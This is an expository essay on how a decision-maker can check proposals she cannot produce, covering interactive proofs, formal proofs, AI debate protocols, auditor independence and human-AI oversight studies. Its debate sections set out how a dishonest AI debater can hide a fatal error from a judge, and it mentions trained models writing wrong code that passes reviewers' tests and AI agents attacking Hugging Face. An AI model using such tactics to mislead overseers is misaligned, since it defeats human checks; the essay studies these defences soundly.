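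Twenty rounds of checking, each with a fresh random list, leave a chance of at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in 1.05 million, of accepting a wrong matrix product. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the twenty rounds take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion for ordinary multiplication. For matrices with 60 rows or fewer, they save no steps.

The guarantee covers every wrong answer, including one that the proposer designed to fool her, but only if he commits to *C* before he can know or predict *r*. If he knew that *r* would be (1, 0), he could put anything in the second column of *C*.

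### Questioning a stronger prover

Interactive proofs let a weak verifier check a much more powerful prover whom she doesn't trust, by asking him questions that he can't predict. Suppose a woman who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that they have different colours. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore give her very good reason to believe him, even though she still can't see the difference.

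In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this method lets a verifier with limited time check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long that took, if she can question a prover with unlimited computing power. These problems form the class PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

A board could use a rough version of the same idea. If a manager says his model predicts which borrowers will default, the directors can give him a mixed set of old loans whose outcomes he has never seen and ask him to pick out the ones that defaulted. They don't need to understand the model to see whether he does better than chance.

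### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, the proposer can supply a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows explicit rules. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate checker verifies (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for a decade or more, in a 249-page manuscript with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the proofs contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

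noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader of such a proof has to trust the kernel and not the AI model. But a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper may change meaning. If the assumptions in a statement contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. When the proposer also translates the problem, as AxiomProver does, it writes both the claim and the proof, so somebody else should compare the translation with the original. That takes far less work than reading 249 pages, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

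When a research-level proof has no formal version, experts have to read the argument itself. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that proofs at this level are hard to verify without expert review.

### Tests that reject correct work

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so its reliability is limited by the skill of the person who chose them. Developers have used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming problems with tests, to compare AI models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is about 82 problems, so at least about one in six of the whole collection has this flaw.

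A test that rejects some good proposals can still be worth using. In the running example, with 97 good proposals and 3 harmful ones, a test that catches every harmful proposal but refuses one good proposal in six yields about 81 points, compared with 67 for approving everything. The test does worse than approving everything if it refuses more than about 31% of the good proposals.

Bad work can also pass tests. In Wen and colleagues' study, trained models wrote wrong programs that passed every test their reviewers devised. This kind of mistake is harder to discover than the rejection of good work, because the person whose work passed has no reason to complain.

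### What checking cannot reach

Some effects of a proposal appear long after the decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) contrasts a programmer, who learns of a compiler error within milliseconds, with an investor, who may wait years to find out whether an investment was good. In cases like the investor's, the veto holder can check only a forecast before deciding.

Checking every statement in a document doesn't reveal what the document leaves out. The FAA's training reviewers could have confirmed each line of their report on the 737 MAX and still not have learned how widely MCAS operated. A veto holder who lists her questions before reading can guard only against omissions she can foresee.

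Some goals are hard to state exactly. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of buying a refrigerator. He couldn't write a test that only the best refrigerator for him would pass, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses quite matches his long-term values. Even a correct proof that a particular model was best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

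Buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods even after buying them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these credence goods in 1973. A patient who has his appendix removed recovers in the same way whether or not it was diseased, so he never learns if he needed the operation. In another of Wentworth's examples, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. If the product fails, none of them can tell whether his own part was to blame.

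A veto holder can learn from experience only if bad approvals eventually look different from good ones. Mergers are partly credence goods, because the directors never see what the company would have been worth without the deal. An expiry date on a new power runs into the same problem if the legislature still can't judge the results when the power comes up for renewal.

### Is checking generally easier?

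Wentworth and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree about how common these difficulties are. Their dispute matters because one plan for making advanced AI safe is to let AI systems do much of the research while people check the results.

Christiano argues from ordinary experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Reviewers don't have to catch every fault, because a meaningful chance of catching each one is often enough to make delegation work. They can also send back anything doubtful. Someone who orders a pile of sand over six inches high and gets one barely over that height can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it precisely.

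His best argument is about security flaws in software. It is very hard to tell whether a program has one, but easy to confirm a flaw once somebody points it out, if necessary by attacking the program. He looked at some results from a contest for code that hides malicious behaviour behind an innocent appearance, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once somebody explained them. AI systems could therefore look for flaws in each other's work, and people would only have to confirm what they found.

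Wentworth replies that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. Someone defending a program has to check all of it, because an attacker needs only one hidden flaw. He thinks buyers miss flaws in ordinary purchases too. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually expect to find faults that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. He doesn't think a formal proof would solve the problem for someone who outsources software, because stating exactly what the program should do takes about as much work as writing it. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he narrows his claim to say that even if most properties are easy to check, one essential property that is hard to check is enough to block delegation.

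Some readers object that his refrigerator is still far better than one he could build, which is a fair reply if the question is whether to buy or build. But a veto holder can't build, so it matters less to her whether checking is easier than producing than whether it catches enough harmful proposals to beat approving or refusing everything. That depends on how harmful the worst proposals are. If she catches two of the three harmful proposals in the running example and wrongly refuses no good ones, she gets 87 points. If each harmful proposal were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the same catch rate would leave her at −903, and she would do better to refuse everything. Christiano's case is strong for ordinary work, where a missed fault does little harm, and Wentworth's gets stronger as that harm grows.

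Christiano's argument about flaws also depends on a critic who can find them. Even if the critic keeps finding flaws and the proposer keeps fixing them, the veto holder doesn't know when none are left.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 to train two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to check the whole argument, because the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach a point she can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function gives a wrong result on a certain input. The author of the change traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which uses an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation,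 and the critic answers that it describes a different version. The judge can look up which version the company uses without reading the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* later added cross-examination. A debater can question a saved copy of her opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so the opponent can't easily change the meaning of an earlier claim. A board can do something similar by questioning the finance director and the project manager separately.

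The proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, after trying debate with people in both roles, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factors below some number *X* and none above it other than itself. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that the number is not prime, so she knows that one of the two claims is false, but she can't tell which without finding out where a factor lies. She has the same difficulty if he splits the range again. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work on a judge, but they could build less obvious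 versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

The general recipe for a dishonest debater is to pick a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, assume it, and repeat. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater therefore almost certainly has a false assumption to build on, and he doesn't have to know which one it is.

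A judge who checks steps at random rarely finds a single wrong one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 of them catches it 2% of the time, and otherwise the argument looks just like an honest one. Freivalds' test avoids this because each round mixes all the entries of the table, so a single wrong entry shows up about half the time. Nobody has a comparable way to mix the steps of an argument in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if the debaters have the resources to find a single flaw in it, or if the argument would still hold despite several flaws.

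### Two protocols against obfuscation

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with ordinary computing power can always win. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, the author would have to document how and why every piece works. The method therefore covers only claims whose complete argument is short enough to write down.

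The 2025 protocol keeps the narrowing but changes the critic's job. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim. At the end a person judges a small question, and the prover gets a larger reward the further the estimates were from the truth in the direction it named.

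Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four sub-claims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 25% chance of being false. Since the prover can't find the false one, it will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If it does the same again, the error falls to about 6 points, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

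Brown-Cohen and colleagues need several assumptions to prove that this works. An honest prover must know the answer to every sub-claim he uses. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the required ratio grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't greatly change the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies find this still holds when almost a sixth of them are seriously flawed. An argument with a hundred essential steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is certain to be false.

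When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones. A veto holder who relied on it would refuse some good proposals, but it should still protect her from bad ones. That protection holds on average over many questions, for systems trained under these rules, so a board voting on one merger would have less reason to count on it. The theorems also assume that the judge answers the small final questions correctly, and experiments with human judges have to test that assumption separately.

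Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the main theorem of an earlier preprint had an error because of how the preprint defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed it.

### The cost of checking as an economic limit

Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of checking will limit how much the economy gains from AI. In their model, more computing power makes work cheaper to automate but doesn't make it cheaper to verify. The cost of verifying a task is

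wage × delay ÷ experience,

where the delay is the time until the true result shows and an experienced reviewer can judge sooner. A firm verifies a task only if this costs less than its budget for the task.

Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour, her experience counts as 2, the delay is 20 hours and the budget is $500. Verification costs $1,000, so the firm skips it. A reviewer with an experience of 5 would cut the cost to $400. But if such reviewers are so scarce that they charge $300 an hour, verification would cost $1,200, which is again over budget.

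The two costs divide work into four kinds:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial" zone | "Runaway risk" zone |
| Costly to automate | "Human artisan" zone | "Pure tacit" zone |

As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate. Those that are too costly to verify fall into the runaway risk zone. Firms still have a reason to automate them, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the harm.

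Catalini and colleagues suggest capping how much AI work a firm uses according to how much of it the firm can verify. If the firm can verify 60% of the work and a tenth of the rest goes against what people want, each 100 units include 4 harmful ones. A firm that can tolerate 2 may use 50 units. If it raises the verifiable share to 80%, it may use 100.

The reported price of AI work can be incomplete. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claims to have spent under $2,000 on each of its ten mathematical results, at its prices for using a model, but didn't say how many other problems it paid for without getting a solution. The figure also leaves out the time of the people who, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

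The model is theoretical, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. Once a check such as running a test becomes automatic, Catalini and colleagues count it as production rather than verification. Verification is then by definition the checking that needs people, so it is bound to be scarce. The model also penalizes the whole delay even when the firm could easily reverse its decision.

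The evidence that AI output is growing faster than people's capacity to check it is also one-sided. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, repeats the researchers' figure that the accuracy of AI coding tools on SWE-bench rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. That figure measures only what AI can produce on tasks that automatic tests can score, and there is no matching figure for how much people can check.

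Their warning about experience does not depend on these figures. Reviewers learn to judge work partly by doing it, so a firm that gives all its junior work to AI may later run short of people who can check the results. To avoid this, it would have to keep paying beginners to do or practise work that AI could do more cheaply.

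## Getting a second opinion and keeping it independent

A veto holder who cannot check a proposal herself can ask somebody who can. This adviser may know as much as the proposer, but he has his own interests, and sometimes the proposer pays him.

### Whom to ask

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, extend Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts who know the facts and speak in turn. The listener always gains by consulting the second expert if the two have opposite biases, but gains nothing if both are biased in the same direction.

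In the budget example, the proposer wants 0.1 more than the project needs, and the listener can set any budget from 0 to 1. Suppose the project needs 0.5 and the proposer claims 0.6. An adviser who also likes large budgets won't object, but one who wants 0.1 less than the project needs will. The listener can make this second adviser's objections credible by accepting only those that cut the claimed budget by at least 0.2.

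Suppose the need is 0.5. If the proposer reports it truthfully, the adviser has no reason to object, because his favourite budget is 0.4 and a cut to 0.3 would suit him no better than 0.5. If the proposer claims 0.6, the adviser objects and the budget is cut to 0.4, which the proposer likes less than 0.5. The threat of a cut fails only when the need is below 0.2, because the budget cannot be cut by the full 0.2 without falling below zero. If the proposer then says only that the need is below 0.2, and the veto holder grants 0.1, her expected loss over all needs is about 0.0007. Her loss was 0.031 with the proposer's advice alone and 0.01 when she let the proposer decide.

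The adviser's own bias must be moderate. If he wanted 0.4 less than the project needs, his objections would have to cut the budget by 0.8, so they could discipline only claims of 0.8 or more. The veto holder learns nothing from two people with extreme and opposite biases.

Two experts with the same bias can still help if the veto holder questions them separately and uses the lower figure, because neither can then raise the budget by exaggerating alone. But both would gain if they agreed beforehand to add 0.1 each. Real experts also make mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't prove either is lying. Glynia (2022) finds that two experts with imperfect information never reveal everything, and reveal part of what they know only if their biases are opposite and everyone knows how imperfect the information is.

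A veto holder gets less from opposed advisers than somebody who sets a budget, because she can only approve or reject. In the earlier yes-or-no example, she would approve projects with a signal of 0.75 or more, and the proposer recommends everything above 0.6. Suppose an adviser who dislikes new projects recommends only those above 0.9. The two disagree about every signal between 0.6 and 0.9, so she can't tell from their disagreement whether the signal is 0.7 or 0.8. She gains 0.08 per project by following either of them, the same as without the adviser. If the adviser's bar were 0.8, she would gain 0.12, but only by following him and ignoring the proposer. To learn more, she needs them to show her something she can check.

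### When opponents bring out the facts

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) studied interested parties who can withhold facts but cannot invent them. They showed that rivalry between such parties can protect even a decision-maker who believes whatever she sees and never wonders what is missing. This requires that whenever she is about to decide wrongly, some party who knows the facts prefers the right decision. If the proposer always wants approval and his opponent always wants refusal, every mistake hurts one of them, and that party will reveal the fact that corrects it.

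Many mergers don't meet this condition. The chief executive, the buyer and a bank whose fee depends on the sale may all want the board to approve, and none of them gains by showing that the price is too low.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) argue that investigators paid to argue opposite sides also search harder. Suppose a board cannot tell how hard an investigator searches, so it pays him a bonus only if his findings move its decision for or against a proposal. Once he has found a strong argument for the proposal, he stops, because an equally strong argument against it would cancel the first and lose him the bonus. If the board instead hires one investigator for each side and pays each a bonus when his side wins, the second has a reason to look for the arguments against. The drawback is that each investigator hides whatever hurts his own case, so the board depends on the other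 to find it.

An opponent can also force the proposer to offer a more accurate test. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 proposals are good, and the proposer wins 60 approvals with a test that passes the 30 good ones and 30 bad ones. Now suppose an opponent who wants refusals runs a second test on those 60 that identifies one good proposal with certainty. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are good, so the veto holder refuses them all and the proposer gets one approval. Against this opponent, each bad proposal that the proposer's test lets through loses him an approval. His best choice is a perfect test, which gets him 30.

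Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) showed when competition between persuaders is sure to help. If each party can add to whatever the others reveal, the decision-maker never learns less than she would if they colluded, whatever the parties' goals. If some party cannot, competition may leave her knowing less. An opponent without access to a company's accounts, or to an AI model before its release, can't run its own test to add to what the proposer reveals.

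### The auditor that Enron paid

An auditor does have access to a company's accounts, but the company pays him. In June 1999 the board of Enron, a Houston energy company, set aside its code of conduct so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run a private partnership that did business with Enron. The board approved a second partnership that October and a third a year later. The deals helped Enron report higher profits and lower debts, and Fastow made more than $30 million from them. The directors required other executives to review each deal and the board's audit committee to look at the deals once a year, but a committee of the board later found that these reviews had been superficial. The directors also relied on Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

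In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, since they thought its accounting was risky. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. A week later Andersen's team met Enron's audit committee and did not pass on these concerns. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, one of its in-house experts who had objected to Enron's accounting, from advising on it.

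That summer an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman that the accounting could ruin the company. She advised him not to have Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals. He chose it anyway and agreed that it would not second-guess Andersen's accounting. The firm reported in October that Enron needed no wider investigation. In November Enron reduced its previously reported profits by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, a verdict the Supreme Court overturned three years later.

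The partner in charge of the Enron audit had far more to lose than Andersen did, and local partners could overrule experts like Bass. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole probably had more reason to protect its name than to protect a single client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors now hires and oversees the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit. The auditor may no longer sell the company most kinds of consulting. The act also created a public board to inspect audit firms.

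### Shopping for ratings

Rating agencies such as Moody's estimate how likely a bond is to default. Investors used to buy the ratings, but since the early 1970s bond issuers have paid for them, so a strict agency risks losing customers. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. House prices fell sharply in those years, so some ratings made in good faith would have proved too high anyway.

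Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) showed that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 50, and each agency's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 3 points of that. An issuer who collects three ratings and publishes only the best gets 51.5 on average. If the bond is so complex that estimates fall up to 30 points either way, the best of three averages 65, and the best of five averages 70. Complexity therefore makes it worthwhile for issuers to shop for the best rating, and the bias grows when they have more agencies to choose from.

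Competition among rating agencies does not help investors when the issuer decides which ratings they see. Investors could correct for the resulting bias if they knew how many ratings the issuer had collected. The bias would shrink if investors commissioned the ratings themselves, but each would prefer that others pay, so some bonds might go unrated. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board choose which agency gave each complex security its first rating, but the final law required only a study of the idea.

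### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have an outside firm audit them, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment that changed this for some plants. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 came under a new system and the rest carried on as before.

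Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings at the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore caught at most about one violator in eight. Some auditors apparently never took the readings.

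The reform made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, largely because the worst polluters cut theirs. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Better reports could change behaviour in Gujarat because the state regulator had the power to close plants, so truthful audits might achieve much less where nobody can act on the findings.

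Duflo and colleagues could show that the whole reform worked but not which parts were responsible, because random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the repeat checks began together at the same plants. An auditor who expects somebody to repeat his readings has a reason to take them properly, whoever pays him, so the repeat checks alone might have produced much of the effect. The fixed fee might also have mattered, if the old fee was too low to pay for honest work. The bonus started a year later, but its effect is hard to separate from what auditors had learned by then.

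### Who checks the AI developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to admit independent evaluators to the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outsiders have mostly tested a model shortly before its release, too late to catch dangerous behaviour during development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo is an evaluator itself and wanted the work, but its argument fits Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition, because a critic without access can't add to what the company reveals.

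Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has started to give access to a team from METR, a nonprofit, and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while nonprofits in its pilots would use their own funding.

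Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Because Accenture is so large, Anthropic's business is probably a small part of its revenue. But Enron's business was also a small part of the revenue of its auditor, Andersen, so the amount at stake for the team doing the work is more informative than the share of the whole firm's revenue.

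Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish in early October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it only redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. A company that can block a report has some of the same power as an issuer who shops for ratings, so it would be useful to publish a list of evaluations begun alongside the reports.

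Outside evaluators also depend on a developer's employees for information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October over alleged breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

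On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the voluntary White House accord that it, Anthropic and other companies signed on 29 September. The accord calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC notes that it remained unclear who would fund these evaluators, how much they would see and who they would report to.

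Three state laws from 2026 set firmer terms. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to designate expert "independent verification organizations", but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire one. California's AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to join a public register from 2029. Illinois went further with SB 315, becoming the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and start in 2028.

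| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can drop the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic or the evaluator | Anthropic |
| White House accord | The company | Not settled | The company |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The developer; the state can withdraw the designation |
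| California AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | The developer; the state can strike the auditor off |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer |

SB 813 and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbid payment that depends on the result. Andersen's fees did not depend on its opinion either, but it could still lose the next year's fees. The Illinois act also bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not define "financial interest," so a joint business venture like Accenture's might or might not count. Its audit rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor after a year.

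In the Illinois audit, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed a safety framework it wrote itself. The developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking, and it redacts the report before publishing it. State officials receive the redacted version, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full one. An official who wanted to repeat part of the audit, as the technical agency did in Gujarat, would not know exactly what the auditor had found.

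AB 1405 restricts auditors' jobs as well as their fees. Auditors may not seek work with a company while they are auditing it, and nobody may audit matters they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that ban. It would have addressed a known problem, since Enron's chief accounting officer was a former auditor at Andersen, Enron's audit firm, but it might also have discouraged the few people with the right skills from becoming auditors.

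An early draft of SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its system was certified when it caused harm (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. Developers therefore have less reason to shop for a lenient certifier, which probably helps keep certifiers independent, but they also have less reason to get certified at all.

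A state could copy more of the Gujarat reform by drawing evaluators at random from a register like California's, paying them from a levy on developers and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. But there are only a handful of qualified groups, so a random draw might often pick one that lacks the right expertise or already works for a competitor. The results would also be harder to compare than in Gujarat, where a second visit to a chimney gives a number to check against the first. Two careful, competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so repeat checks would work best for the parts of an evaluation that someone else can rerun.

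A developer might also tell an evaluator assigned to it less than one it chose, as a chief executive may tell a strict board less than a friendly one. One compromise would be to let the developer choose the evaluator who works inside it and have the state assign another to repeat a sample of the work.

Under the published terms of these arrangements, the company decides whether to go ahead with a release, and the evaluator cannot stop it. A board that wants to use its own veto over a release could hire an evaluator itself and have the findings sent straight to the directors, as American law requires for the auditors of listed companies.

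## Using AI advisers to assess AI proposals

A company whose AI agents propose hundreds of changes a day can't send each one to an outside expert, but it can have another AI system review them as fast as the agents write them. Anthropic's automatic checker for Claude Code already works this way, and it blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But a person with an AI adviser still has to decide what to do with its advice, and how well she does so depends on the kind of advice it gives.

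### Five kinds of help

Suppose an AI agent asks a manager for permission to delete an old customer database, and she consults an AI adviser.

The adviser may give the veto holder a verdict, such as "safe to approve", perhaps with reasons and a level of confidence. She then only has to judge whether to believe it. But if she couldn't judge the proposal, she may not be able to judge the reasons either.

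A critique points to a specific flaw, for example that the billing program still reads two of the database's tables. The veto holder has to find out whether this is true, since the critic may have made it up, and whether it matters. The critic may also have missed a worse flaw.

The adviser can instead gather evidence and leave the conclusion to her. It might list every program that opened the database in the past month. She then has to work out what the list implies and whether a month is long enough, since a program that runs once a year might not appear. Even true evidence can steer her, because its framing affects how people interpret it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

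The veto holder can also hear two AI systems debate and decide which is right. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may be able to question it. An agent that defends its own proposal acts as a consultant, so the comparison suggests how much an opponent would help her judge the proposal.

Finally, the adviser can decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to her. She still has to judge the hard cases, and somebody has to settle beforehand how confident the adviser must be to decide alone. If it is confidently wrong about the database, she never sees the request.

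According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using oversight methods such as debate in production. The evidence on these methods therefore comes mostly from experiments.

### Checking 1,918 sentences

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared all of these except a separate critique. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim in a sentence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, using its most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

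| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI checker | 87.7% |
| The checker when confident, otherwise a majority of people | 89.3% |
| The same split, with people seeing the checker's evidence | 91.3% |

The checker was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate on the sentences it was unsure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority judgment of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people therefore added about 30 correct judgments on net, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

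Jain and colleagues then asked people to rate the sentences the checker was unsure about, and showed them different parts of its output. People who saw only its search results and the quotations it chose did better than people without help when its verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). The quotations may have been useful even when the checker's verdict was wrong.

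People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts were 84% to 86% accurate when the checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, which researchers call over-reliance. Neither showing the checker's fairly accurate confidence scores nor warning people that the verdict could be wrong prevented this. When the checker was wrong, showing only an overall verdict had no significant effect on people's accuracy, but showing the verdict with a confidence score lowered it.

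In the debate version, people saw one full write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. The write-ups neither helped nor misled them. This version had twice as much text as any other, so people may have ignored it.

The 91.3% figure is probably a little too high. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on the same sentences they used to score it. The raters who saw the evidence also included people who had practised in earlier rounds.

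Raters improved with practice. When people from the same pool came back for a third round, a single unaided rater was right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, though some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. The evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Either way, a veto holder who judges the same kind of proposal every week shouldn't assume that the help she needed in the first month still helps her in the sixth.

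### When people stop correcting the AI

Rishub Jain later led a larger study with less encouraging results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents, and the researchers picked tasks on which AI models often fail. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so somebody who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

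Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, people chose from Sonnet's three best answers, which appeared in random order with short reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Three candidate answers | Task divided into parts |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
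| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |
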